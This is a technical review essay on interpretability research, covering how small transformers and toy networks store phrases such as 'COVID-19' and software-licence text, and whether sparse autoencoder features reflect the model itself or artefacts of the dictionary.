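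Keeping the positions separate also uses up dimensions. Zanzotto and colleagues give each of h tokens its own slot of d/h dimensions. For four tokens in a 128-dimensional vector, that is 32 dimensions each, and they warn that tokens become hard to distinguish when the slots are too small. Their multi-layer version avoids this by encoding short runs of tokens as single units and then combining the units. With two inputs per step and three layers, it can handle eight tokens. A one-layer transformer can't build a phrase this way, because its heads receive only the original embeddings.

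It isn't clear how much word order matters in practice. A scrambled phrase like "PARTICULAR A FOR FITNESS" hardly ever appears in real text, so a neuron that ignored word order would still fire almost exclusively in licences. Researchers could check this by scrambling the phrase and seeing whether the feature still fires.

Depth matters more when the continuation changes between documents. Bietti and colleagues trained transformers on sequences in which each trigger token was always followed by the same output token within a sequence, but the output token varied between sequences. When the trigger tokens were fixed, a two-layer model predicted these outputs with over 99% accuracy, compared with around 55% for a one-layer model. The two-layer model had learned an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. Bietti and colleagues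 suggest that the one-layer model may do worse because a single attention layer can't easily capture three-way interactions. A model can complete "COVID-19" without an induction head because the continuation is the same in every document and can be stored in the model's weights.

### What each kind of layer can store

Bietti and colleagues treat a weight matrix as an associative memory, which stores pairs of inputs and outputs:

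W = Σ α_ij v_j u_iᵀ

Each term pairs an input vector u_i with an output vector v_j, at strength α_ij. Multiplying W by u_i gives the output vectors paired with u_i, plus noise from the other pairs. The noise stays small if the input vectors are nearly at right angles. Random vectors in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 0.09 for d = 128. Bietti and colleagues also show that gradient descent produces a matrix of this form when the embeddings are fixed.

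*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) applies this idea to a task that closely resembles a skip-trigram. Each sequence contains a subject token and a relation token, such as "France" and "capital", at random positions among irrelevant tokens. The model must predict the answer, "Paris". The paper proves that a one-layer transformer can store all the facts either in its attention heads or in its MLP, if the part it uses is large enough.

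If the facts are in the attention heads, "France" raises every answer about France and "capital" raises every capital city. "Paris" gets both boosts, and no other token gets more than one. This puts "Paris" first, but its probability depends on the size of the boosts. If each boost is 4 and 30 wrong answers get one each, "Paris" has a probability of about 65%. If each boost is 8, the probability is about 99%. The same addition would work for "keep in mind" if "keep" raises "mind" and "bay", and "in" raises "mind" but not "bay".

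If the MLP stores the facts, the attention heads pick out the two relevant tokens and pass on the sum of their vectors, which the MLP maps to the answer. The sum loses the tokens' order. This is harmless for facts, because a subject can't be mistaken for a relation, but it could matter for an arbitrary trigram, whose first two tokens may be able to appear in either order. The proof also assumes a polynomial activation function, whereas the model Bricken and colleagues studied uses ReLU.

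Nichani and colleagues trained transformers of many shapes on randomly generated facts. The number of facts a model could learn to at least 99% accuracy grew in proportion to its total number of parameters. In one test with 32 subjects and 32 relations, they could move parameters from the MLP to attention, or the other way round, and keep accuracy near 100%, as long as the attention heads were large enough to pick out the relevant tokens.

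In theory, a full d × d matrix can store about d² pairs and an MLP with m neurons can store about md, ignoring logarithmic factors. With the sizes in *Towards Monosemanticity*, d = 128 and m = 512, that is 16,384 pairs for one full matrix and 65,536 for the MLP, or about four times as many.

However, the logarithmic factors matter a lot at this size. According to *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026), Nichani and colleagues' proof for a single matrix requires d² to be much larger than n(log n)⁴, where n is the number of pairs. With natural logarithms and no other constants, that covers fewer than 60 pairs when d is 128. Nichani and colleagues' own experiments fit a weaker requirement, with d² proportional to n log n, which would allow about 2,000 pairs. These figures are very rough, but they show that we can't use the formulas to determine how many trigrams a small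 model holds.

The result for a single matrix also assumes that every input has a different output. Without that assumption, capacity can fall to about d. This is a serious limitation for language, since very many prefixes are followed by "the". The MLP result allows inputs to share an output, but the MLP must have at least about as many neurons as the largest number of inputs with the same output.

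A more literal lookup table needs far more neurons. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes an MLP that uses three neurons for each pairing of a subject with an answer and recovers any one of subject, relation and answer from the other two. An MLP with 512 neurons could store only 170 pairings this way. The paper notes that Nichani and colleagues' construction is more efficient because it lets embeddings overlap. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) continues the search for MLPs that store facts efficiently. A small language model with many trigram features would have to share neurons among them in a similar way.

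These results concern what a model could store, while *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) examines where a trained model stores associations. In its task, a trigger token is followed half the time by a generic token that is the same in every sequence, and otherwise by a token specific to the sequence. A two-layer transformer learned to predict the generic token first. Removing the second-layer MLP made the model predict the sequence-specific token with a probability of about 0.98. The MLP had stored the fixed association, and attention handled the part that depended on the context.

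Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, behaved similarly. After "Madrid is located in", it gave "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" 0.079. Reducing the rank of some of its MLP weight matrices lowered the probability of "the" to 0.027 and raised that of "Spain" to 0.300.

This seems to suggest that "COVID-19", as a fixed association, belongs in the MLP. Chen and colleagues say their account could extend from bigrams to longer n-grams if positional heads supply the earlier tokens. But the embedding and unembedding matrices in their toy model are random and aren't trained, so the direct path can't learn which token follows which, and some other part of the model has to. When they trained a model without MLPs, attention stored the generic token as well, in a small part of its value matrix. Fixed associations are apparently stored in the MLP when there is one, but attention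 can store them without it.

*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) builds this division into a model, with an induction head that copies from the context and a feed-forward layer that holds knowledge from pretraining. Because the researchers chose the weights, the model shows only that this arrangement is possible.

### Why a trained model might use both

One possible reason is that the MLP makes sharper conjunctions. Bricken and colleagues note that attention can largely implement functions with two inputs and one output, while MLPs are well suited to conjunctions of many tokens. A trigram has only two inputs, so by this reasoning it doesn't need the MLP, although a licence feature might. But the "keep" example shows that attention heads make errors even with two inputs. Bricken and colleagues don't test whether those errors explain the "19" feature.

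Attention heads may also be too small to hold all the patterns. Elhage and colleagues say that a head often has 64 or 128 dimensions, which caps the rank of its OV matrix, or roughly how many independent patterns it can hold. A single trigram needs very little of that rank. A later update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a training penalty that would favour splitting independent skip-trigrams into separate heads, with matrices of rank one. Head size would become a limit only if thousands of patterns had to share the same few heads. The experiments by Nichani and colleagues come closest to testing this, and they show that trained models can store facts in either attention or MLP layers, depending on which has room. But the facts were random and equally common, unlike the patterns in real text.

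Another possibility is that the MLP corrects the attention heads' mistakes. If attention wrongly promotes "bay" after "keep in", a neuron that detects "keep" and "in" could lower the logit for "bay". If so, some trigram features should have strongly negative logit weights for exactly the tokens that attention promotes by mistake. This would be fairly easy to check in a one-layer model, where both sets of numbers can be computed directly from the weights.

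Attention and MLP layers may also both learn a trigram for no special reason. Whenever "19" follows "COVID-" in training, gradient descent adjusts every part of the model that can make "19" more likely. It doesn't assign each pattern to a single part, so both layers may learn some of it. Chen and colleagues offer some support for this, because they attribute the MLP's early lead on fixed associations to noise in the gradients rather than to a limitation of attention. This explanation seems at least as likely as the others. If it is right, we can't infer much about whether the MLP was needed from finding a trigram there.

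Researchers could help decide this by training a matching model without an MLP and measuring how well it predicts "19" after "COVID-", scoring the first mention in each document separately from later ones. Copying heads may account for most of the prediction on later mentions. If the model without an MLP did much worse than the original on first mentions, that would be good evidence that the MLP adds something attention can't easily supply.

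## Toy models that store single training examples

A one-layer model with 512 neurons can't give every phrase its own neuron, so if it stores phrases like the software licence, it must pack them in some other way. Henighan, Carter and colleagues proposed one in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), nine months before *Towards Monosemanticity*. A network could memorise text as a lookup table, with a detector for each sequence that outputs whatever comes next. Giving each detector its own neuron would be wasteful, because each neuron would be inactive on almost all text. But detectors this narrow would almost never fire together, so the network could store them in superposition instead.

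Henighan and colleagues tested the idea on a much simpler task than language. They used the kind of toy network that Elhage and colleagues had used to demonstrate superposition, but trained it on a limited set of examples. Elhage and colleagues had trained theirs on an endless supply of new examples, which left nothing to memorise.

### A polygon of examples

Each input is a list of 10,000 numbers that stand for features. Each number is zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise random between 0 and 1, so a typical example has about ten active features. Henighan and colleagues scaled every example to length one and trained this network to reproduce its input:

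h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix W maps the 10,000 features to m = 2 hidden dimensions, so h is a point on a plane. Training adjusts W and the biases b to minimise the squared difference between x′ and x over a fixed set of T examples.

When the number of training examples, T, is small, the columns of W, one for each feature, are scattered irregularly, but the hidden vectors of the training examples form a regular polygon with T corners. The network represents each example with its own direction, regardless of which features it contains. Henighan and colleagues call such a direction a data-point feature, as opposed to a generalising feature, which recurs across many examples.

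We can work out why a polygon is enough. Two examples with about ten active features each, out of 10,000, share one only about 1% of the time, so suppose that no two share any. W can then send each example i to its own corner hᵢ, at distance r from the centre. When example j is the input, a feature that has the value a in example i receives the signal

a (hᵢ · hⱼ) = a r² cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two corners. The signal is a r² for the correct example and at most a r² cos(2π/T) for any other. A bias of −a(r² − 1) reduces the correct signal to exactly a, and the ReLU sets all the others to zero as long as r²(1 − cos(2π/T)) is at least 1. The network can therefore store any number of such examples, if its weights can be large enough and its arithmetic precise enough.

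When a polygon holds more examples, an input must also match a stored example more closely to produce any output. Suppose an input partly resembles one stored example, with a dot product of s instead of 1, and the rest of it resembles none of them. The output for each of the example's features is then a(1 − (1 − s)r²), or zero if that is negative. With the smallest workable r, the output is zero unless s is greater than cos(2π/T).

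To measure how much of the hidden space an example has to itself, Henighan and colleagues define its dimensionality as

D = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

where ĥᵢ is hᵢ scaled to length one. If no other example has any component in that direction, D is 1. In a polygon, every hidden vector has length r, so the numerator is r² and each term in the sum is r² times a squared cosine. For a pentagon, the squared cosines are about 1, 0.10, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.10, which add up to 2.5, so D is 1/2.5, or 0.4. For any polygon with T corners they add up to T/2, so D = 2/T, or m/T. The networks trained on small datasets followed this formula.

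| Examples stored (T) | Smallest workable r | Match needed for any output | Dimensionality (2/T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 22.5 | 0.998 | 0.02 |

With a hundred stored examples, the ideal network responds only to near-perfect copies. This is how a detector for one exact phrase should behave.

### Five features out of ten thousand

On large datasets, the polygon of training examples disappears. Five of the 10,000 features have high dimensionality and form a pentagon, and the network barely represents the rest. Henighan and colleagues call this the generalising regime.

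Five features account for about 0.05% of an example's squared length on average, so representing them perfectly removes very little of the error. But representing them helps with any new example that contains them, whereas storing training examples as a polygon does not help with new data.

Between the two regimes, the error on new examples rises before it falls as the amount of training data grows, a known pattern called double descent. Henighan and colleagues conclude that overfitting and memorisation may occur when a model uses data-point features instead of generalising ones. They call this a "naive mechanistic theory" and expect it to be too simple.

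In a comment published with the paper, Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, replicated the main result and found the same regimes. But in his replication, generalising features appeared at 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and the error on new data in the middle regime reached 5,000, compared with about 1.01 in the original. Neither Jermyn nor the original team could explain the differences.

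Jermyn also asked what determines when generalisation begins. Changing the sparsity moved the boundary, and networks with very different sparsities all began to generalise once each feature had appeared in the data roughly ten times, which takes about 10,000 examples if the probability is 0.001 per example. The pattern was less tidy in networks with more hidden dimensions, and Jermyn thought this might not be the full explanation. Another possibility was that the network runs out of room for data points, perhaps because weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, limits how far the polygon can grow, but changing the weight decay didn't move the boundary.

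Marius Hobbhahn replicated the work with 1,000 features, each zero with probability 0.99. He found similar arrangements, as well as double descent with other loss functions and with a ReLU in the hidden layer. In Hobbhahn's *More findings on maximal data dimension*, the transition occurs at one-tenth of the original dataset size. Jermyn's rule predicts this, since each feature is active ten times as often.

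### One example repeated

The licence phrase occurs many times in the training data, so Jermyn's experiments with repeated examples are closer to its case. With 30,000 examples, the network would normally learn five generalising features. When one example appeared five times, the network stored it in place of one of those features. When more than five examples were repeated, the network stored five of them and learned no generalising features. Repeating an example only two or three times made no difference.

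Jermyn gave a rough argument for where the threshold should be. Let N be the number of features, 1 − S the probability that each is active, and A its typical size when active. Learning one generalising feature helps on the T(1 − S) examples that contain it, for a total benefit of about AT(1 − S). Storing one example that appears R times helps with all N(1 − S) of its active features each time, for a total benefit of about RNA(1 − S). Storing the example is therefore worth more when

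R > T/N

up to a constant factor. With T = 30,000 and N = 10,000, the ratio is 3, which fits the change between three and five repeats. Across a wider range of settings, the boundary was close to R = 0.4 T/N when T/N was large, but networks needed more repeats than this when it was small.

Dividing both sides by T shows that an example's share of the dataset matters, not its raw count. If the dataset doubles, the example must appear twice as many times to be worth storing. Programmers paste the same licence header into new files, so its share needn't shrink as the corpus grows. If the argument applies to language, storing the header could remain worthwhile however much text a model is trained on. But a frequently repeated example is also a recurring pattern in the data, so the distinction between data-point and generalising features becomes less clear.

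### The middle regime explained

Henighan and colleagues couldn't interpret what the networks did between the two regimes, and worried that it might be a counterexample to the idea that networks store linear features in superposition. In the same July 2023 update that describes the two cancelling heads, Anthropic's Jermyn, Olah and Henighan traced most of this behaviour to failed optimisation. Training is difficult with only two hidden dimensions, and it had often produced poor solutions.

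The researchers tried a range of learning rates and found that memorising gives the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples. Beyond that, the best solution changes abruptly to the generalising one. They expect this kind of optimisation failure to be much less common in realistic models, which have more dimensions.

Jermyn's rule of ten therefore seems to describe when training under those settings happens to find the generalising solution, not when that solution becomes the best fit to the training data. At 500,000 examples, each feature has appeared about 500 times, not ten.

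Better training also showed that, from about 1,000 examples upwards, the network gradually moves from storing single examples to storing clusters of related ones. Storing single examples relies on them not overlapping, and larger datasets contain more overlap. Using the 1% figure from earlier, an example shares an active feature with about one other in a dataset of 100, and with about 1,000 others in a dataset of 100,000.

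A cluster feature is tied to several particular training examples. Such a feature is probably a better model of the licence features than the original polygon, since copies of a licence header appear in files with different project names and surrounding code.

### Searching for stored examples in a classifier

Chris Olah tried to detect memorised examples in a slightly more realistic network, a classifier for handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with one hidden layer of 512 units. A memorised digit may still activate some general features, such as a curved stroke. He therefore looked for the direction v in which each example stands out most:

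D* = max over v of (v · hᵢ)² / Σⱼ (v · hⱼ)²

Most digits had similar scores, but a few scored almost 100 times higher than typical ones, and these tended to look strange. Olah was tempted to think the network had memorised them, but called the evidence far from conclusive.

Hobbhahn reproduced the curve, but found that both it and the ranking of the digits hardly changed between the untrained network and the fully trained one, even though a network with random weights can't have memorised anything. One likely explanation is that D* measures how unusual an example's activations are, and a strange digit produces unusual activations even with random weights. If so, a high D* score isn't evidence of memorisation unless training has raised it.

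Repeated phrases are another problem for applying D* to text. If a phrase appears R times with identical activations, every copy adds the same amount to the denominator, so no copy can score above 1/R. The measure would therefore give low scores to the passages that a language model is most likely to memorise. A version for language would have to treat all copies of a phrase as one item.

### From the toy network to the licence phrase

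The sparsity argument applies well to small language models because it was originally about phrases in language. The repeated-example experiment also shows that a network can store special cases alongside ordinary features, and the dictionary from *Towards Monosemanticity* appears to contain both.

However, the toy network has an easier task, because it gets all of an example's features at once and only has to reproduce them. A language model has to combine tokens from several positions, recognise the combination and predict something that isn't in the input. Shi, Li and colleagues distinguish storing features from computing new ones in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). They report that, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks with sparse inputs, a network of fixed depth needs more width to compute every task than a layer needs to store the answers. Recognising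 a phrase is a computation of this kind, so the number of examples that fit into a polygon is weak evidence of how many phrases an MLP can detect.

The amount of data also differs greatly. Each toy network went through its dataset 50,000 times, whereas most passages in a large text corpus appear once or a few times. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much random data small transformers could store. A one-layer model with 128 dimensions, the same width as Anthropic's, held about 1.7 million bits, or roughly 200 kilobytes. A larger vocabulary would raise that figure, but Anthropic's model was trained on 100 billion tokens and could have stored only a tiny fraction of them individually. Repeated text like the licence is therefore the most plausible thing for it to store.

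### Tests in transformers

Morris and colleagues' results come close to the theory's main prediction. They count a passage as memorised to the extent that the trained model can encode it in fewer bits than a reference model can. On random data, their models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text with duplicates removed, memorisation gave way to generalisation when the dataset exceeded the model's capacity, and double descent appeared at the same point. They suggest that a full model has to share information between examples. Jermyn's weight-decay test counted against a similar explanation in the toy network, though he didn't test it by changing the model's size.

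All of this evidence concerns the models' outputs, so it doesn't show whether they used data-point features. By this measure, the licence phrase might not count as memorised, because a good reference model would predict it too.

In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026), Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott argue for the opposite order, in which models generalise before they memorise. They trained small transformers on six-token strings from an artificial grammar. A uniform guess gives a loss of 35.4 bits per string and perfect knowledge of the grammar gives 20.9, so a model can get below 20.9 on training strings only by learning which ones it was trained on. At first, the loss on training strings and new strings fell together towards 20.9. In the larger models, the loss on training strings later fell below that level while the loss on new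 strings rose.

The two results may not conflict, because Morris and colleagues compare datasets of different sizes, while Wang and colleagues follow training on a fixed dataset. Jermyn saw a similar sequence in the toy network, where some runs with 10,000 examples briefly learned generalising features and then lost them. The July 2023 result helps explain this, since memorising still gives the lowest training loss at that dataset size.

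*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) examines text diffusion models, which learn to restore corrupted text. As the training set grows, these models can repair less damage to their training examples. The crowded polygon behaves similarly, though this doesn't show that the mechanism is the same.

The closest test of the mechanism is in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* by Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026). They trained transformers, some with a single attention layer, on 100,000 random 100-bit sequences, repeating some far more often than others. Halfway through training, they replaced all the sequences with new ones, and the models forgot the originals. When they put the old MLP weights back into a one-layer model but kept the new attention weights, accuracy on the original sequences rose back above chance, so the MLP must have stored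 some of the information about them.

Attention apparently supplied information about which sequence the model was processing, and the MLP used it to produce the next bit. A simple linear classifier could identify the sequence from the attention output with over 80% accuracy, but from the MLP output with less than 50%. This fits the account in which attention brings in the earlier tokens of the licence phrase and the MLP detects their combination. However, the toy models' sequences always started at the first position, and many heads attended to fixed positions, whereas a licence phrase can start anywhere.

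Nguyen and colleagues also found that models memorised faster as training went on. Their largest one-layer model eventually stored some new sequences after a single presentation. If real language models behave like this, a fixed threshold such as R > T/N is too simple, because the number of repeats needed would fall during training.

Other work supports parts of the theory in trained language models. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) finds strong superposition in them that quantitatively matches a toy model, but this result concerns features in general rather than features for single examples. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) separates weight directions by how sharply the loss changes along them, and finds that high-curvature directions mostly support shared structure while low-curvature ones mostly support recitation. This suggests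 two kinds of storage, but a low-curvature direction in the weights isn't the same as a feature for one passage.

None of these results shows that a language model gives a memorised passage its own direction. Nguyen and colleagues' experiments show that the MLP stores sequences, but not whether each sequence has a separate direction. Because random bits contain nothing to generalise, they also can't show how stored sequences compete with generalising features. A more direct test would be to plant a made-up sentence in ordinary training text at several frequencies, train a one-layer model on each version, and look for a direction in the MLP that responds only to that sentence. If Jermyn's argument also holds for language models, the direction should appear once the sentence makes up a large enough share of the text, and should disappear if the corpus is doubled without adding copies of the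 sentence.

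## How far the dictionary itself produces sequence-specific features

Even if a planted sentence turned out to have its own direction, the autoencoder that found the direction could also have produced it. An autoencoder learns from a model's activations on ordinary text, where some short sequences are much more common than others. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, counted n-grams in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and found that many were more than a million times as common as an arbitrary one.

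The activation at a position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so a frequent sequence tends to produce similar activations each time it appears. A dictionary entry for that sequence lowers the reconstruction error every time, even if the model makes no particular use of the sequence. For the dictionary to learn a "COVID-" feature, the activations at the hyphen only have to differ from activations elsewhere. They would in almost any network with attention, since some information about "COVID" reaches the hyphen.

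### Dictionaries trained on random networks

To test how much the dictionary itself contributes, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer model, which kept the values but destroyed their arrangement. They then trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. Many of its features fired on single tokens, such as "span", "file", "nature" and the full stop. The others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of them. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the token distribution alone does.

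This is mildly reassuring about the "COVID-19" feature. A feature that fired only after "COVID-" would have been easy to interpret, so the team would probably have noticed if the shuffled model had many like it. But random attention heads still pass some of the "COVID" vector to the hyphen, and random neurons still respond to the mixture, so a large enough dictionary might still contain a feature for the pair. The licence features appeared only in large dictionaries like A/4, so a fair control for them would need a shuffled model with a dictionary of that size.

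The contrast between trained and random networks is less clear in larger models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the residual streams of open Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several random versions. They also ran a control that gave each occurrence of a token, such as "COVID", a new random vector.

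To score a feature, one language model explained when it fires. A language model then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens in other passages activated the feature. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider in the smallest Pythia models, which Heap and colleagues see as consistent with Anthropic's one-layer result.

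One possible explanation is that the input text is already sparse and a random network preserves this sparsity. Suppose a token's embedding is x = Dz, where z is a list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and the columns of D are feature directions. A random matrix W turns x into Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an autoencoder can recover the same features from either vector. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs look sparser, and they don't decide which effect matters more.

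They did find one difference between trained and random models. For each feature, they measured how widely its activity was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ_t p_t log p_t

Here p_t is token t's share of the feature's total activity in the examples that activate it most. A feature that fires on a single token has H = 0. H rose in later layers of the trained models, as features came to depend less on the current token, but stayed low in the random models. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that high average scores don't show that autoencoders have learned something interesting, not that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

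This measure can't identify trigram features. A feature that fires on a hyphen only after "COVID" has H = 0, the same as a feature that fires on every hyphen. A better measure would be the number of distinct two- or three-token sequences that activate a feature, compared between trained and random models.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues reversed the experiment by training partly random dictionaries on real models. In one version, the feature directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. On activations from models such as Google's Gemma-2-2B, the partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary dictionaries. On a test of editing the model's behaviour through dictionary features, they scored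 0.73, against 0.72 for ordinary dictionaries.

In the version with movable directions, the directions are only partly random. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to that point, whereas two random vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Even so, the results are a good reason not to treat a high average score as evidence for any particular feature.

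The same team also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were far more common than others, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Frequency bias can therefore hide real features as well as produce doubtful ones. A dictionary may easily miss a feature for a rare phrase even if the model has one, so failing to find it is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

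### Common sequences in GPT-2

Dooms and Wilhelm looked for the effect of token frequency in public dictionaries for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. They estimated that 35–45% of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common bigrams.

Researchers tested features by giving the model very short inputs. If a feature fires when the input is only the marker that begins every text and one token, it can't depend on earlier words. In layer 8, 76% of features fired for at least one such input. Most of these also matched at least one of the tokens predicted from the short inputs. A minority of the layer's features responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these seemed to have more interesting meanings.

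The single-token and bigram groups probably overlap, because a feature that fires on "19" alone will often fire on a pair that ends in "19". If the bigram group includes the whole single-token group, roughly 25–35% of the features need a second token. That would make short-sequence features quite common in GPT-2. However, many of those bigrams may be words that the tokeniser splits in two.

Short sequences can account for so many features because they determine much of the activation. Dooms and Wilhelm compared the model's normal activation at a position with its activation when given only the last few tokens. In GPT-2 small, the last three tokens were generally enough for a good approximation at every depth. But in a forum version of *Tokenized SAEs*, they note that these approximations don't predict the next token as well as the full activations do. An autoencoder trained to reconstruct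 activations can therefore score well by representing the last few tokens, while missing smaller differences that matter more to the model's predictions.

Features in larger dictionaries were also more token-specific, tending to respond to only a few isolated tokens rather than many. In Anthropic's work, single-token features instead split into narrower, context-dependent ones as the dictionary grew. The two results are compatible because testing isolated tokens reveals little about a feature that needs context. Both suggest that enlarging the dictionary makes narrow features more likely to appear, even though the underlying model stays the same.

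### A lookup table for the present token

If the autoencoder spends much of its dictionary on the present token, one remedy is to supply that information separately. Dooms and Wilhelm add a table with one learned vector per vocabulary token, so the reconstruction becomes

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + T(t)

where T(t) is the table entry for the present token t. They set each entry initially from the model's activation on that token alone and then let training adjust it. The table plays no part in computing fᵢ(x), but it reduces the error that the features have to explain. A feature that only says "the present token is a hyphen" then has almost nothing to add.

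On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the new autoencoders matched the usual reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active features. Fewer than 5% of their features fired on any single isolated token. Dooms and Wilhelm also scored 20 features from each dictionary, without knowing which dictionary they came from, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). Adding the lookup table raised the average score from 1.7 to 3.0 for one design and from 1.1 to 2.9 for another, though they warn that these samples are very small. The new autoencoders also had more dead features, in some cases twice as many as usual.

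The improvement also occurs in Pythia-1.4B, as well as GPT-2. On three Pythia layers, the table reduced the extra prediction loss caused by using the reconstruction, for example from 7.6% to 4.5% at layer 12.

The table captures only what depends on the current token, so it would not remove a genuine trigram feature. In a sample of features from one of the new dictionaries, Dooms and Wilhelm still found several for bigrams, including one for phrases like "shown that" and "found that". They suggest extending the table to n-grams. An autoencoder with a table entry for "COVID-" would presumably not need a separate feature for it, but this wouldn't show whether the model computes anything special from that pair of tokens.

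It is also uncertain how well these findings apply to Anthropic's dictionaries, because Dooms and Wilhelm studied the residual stream, whereas Bricken and colleagues studied MLP activations. Dooms and Wilhelm acknowledge that the table may not help with MLPs and say they have no real answer to that objection.

### How common single-token features are

*Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* surveys 3.5 million features across five models and reports that features for one word and its variants concentrate in the first layer. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, use a similar definition for 3.9 million features across six models. For each feature, they take the 20 tokens that activate it most and require the following:

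- The strongest activation, v₁, is well above the second strongest, v₂, with (v₁ − v₂)/v₁ at least 0.3.
- One token and its variants fill at least 60% of the 20 places.
- The token begins a word, which excludes fragments from the middle of words.

Only 364 features in GPT-2 small passed, and 91% of them were in the first layer. Cho and colleagues report the 364 as 1.48% of features, but they divide by the number of features in one layer. The share across all 12 layers is about 0.12%. Even their loosest thresholds give about 2.4%.

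These figures are far below Dooms and Wilhelm's 35–45%, though both studies used the same family of public dictionaries. Dooms and Wilhelm count features that mainly reconstruct common tokens, including features that several tokens share, while Cho and colleagues require one token to stand out sharply from the rest. Neither method cleanly separates single-token features from phrase features. For example, a feature that fires on "PARTICULAR" only inside a software licence could pass all three of Cho and colleagues' tests and count as a feature for that word.

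The choice of dictionary also has a large effect. Cho and colleagues found that single-token features made up a share of a layer 46 times as large in the GemmaScope dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B as in the LlamaScope dictionaries for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The models differ too, so the dictionaries may not explain the whole gap. Some of the gap also comes from the detection method, because converting the LlamaScope dictionaries to a different activation function changes the activations that the tests use. When Cho and colleagues instead looked for feature directions close to a token's embedding, they found 2,872 single-token features in LlamaScope.

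Cho and colleagues used this second method to choose features for ablation. Setting a feature to zero caused a statistically significant drop in its token's logit in 178 of 208 combinations of model, dictionary and layer. With LlamaScope dictionaries, though, the effect was usually brief. In 96–98% of cases, the token recovered to within twice its original rank, so a token that had ranked fifth would end up tenth or better. They suspect the difference comes from how the dictionaries were trained, since changing only the activation function didn't produce it.

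This shows that the directions affect the model's output, but a trigram feature needs a different test. Cho and colleagues measured the effect on the token that the feature represents, whereas the "COVID-19" feature fires on a hyphen and should affect "19". Their result is also partly expected from the architecture, because some models, including GPT-2, use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. In those models, if a direction points towards a token's embedding, removing it near the output lowers that token's logit almost automatically.

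### A repeated example that the model never stored

In the toy models that store training examples, the network itself was trained on one example many times. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows that repeating an example in the dictionary's training data can produce a feature specific to that example, even when the model has not stored any training examples.

Olah uses a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that receives a layer's input and predicts its output. The "model" simply takes the absolute value of each number in a list, which two ReLUs can do exactly:

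y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

This model treats every position independently and has no special treatment for any particular list. On random sparse lists, the transcoder learned nearly the right solution, with a feature for each ReLU. Olah then made one list, p, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that contributes

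p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output, where λ and b are learned constants. This feature fires on p and outputs p. The transcoder had memorised an example that the model had not.

The sparsity penalty favours the memorising solution because it needs only one active feature to reproduce p, while the faithful solution needs three. Olah found that the effect depended on the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, so more of one can partly make up for less of the other.

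The error shows up when the input changes slightly. With λ = 1 and b = 2, the extra feature alone gives the correct output on p, (1, 1, 1), in the first three positions. If the first input falls to 0.9, the model outputs (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) because it scales all three positions together. Olah proposes penalising such differences in how the outputs respond to small changes in the inputs. The penalty removed the memorising feature in the toy example but left some ordinary features slightly distorted.

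Olah describes the work as very preliminary, and it concerns transcoders, which imitate a computation, rather than autoencoders like Anthropic's, which only describe activations. But an autoencoder's sparsity penalty can also favour one combined feature over separate features for "the" and physics. Because the licence is common, a dictionary entry combining capital letters, legal text and the word "FOR" would often be useful, even if the model never treats the combination as a unit.

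Olah notes that real models very likely memorise some examples, and a dictionary should then have features for them. The licence is a difficult case because its repetition affects both the language model and the dictionary. A researcher could separate the two effects by training a language model on text without licences, then training a dictionary on its activations from text that includes them. If the dictionary still had a feature specific to "FITNESS FOR", that feature would not be evidence that the model had stored the phrase.

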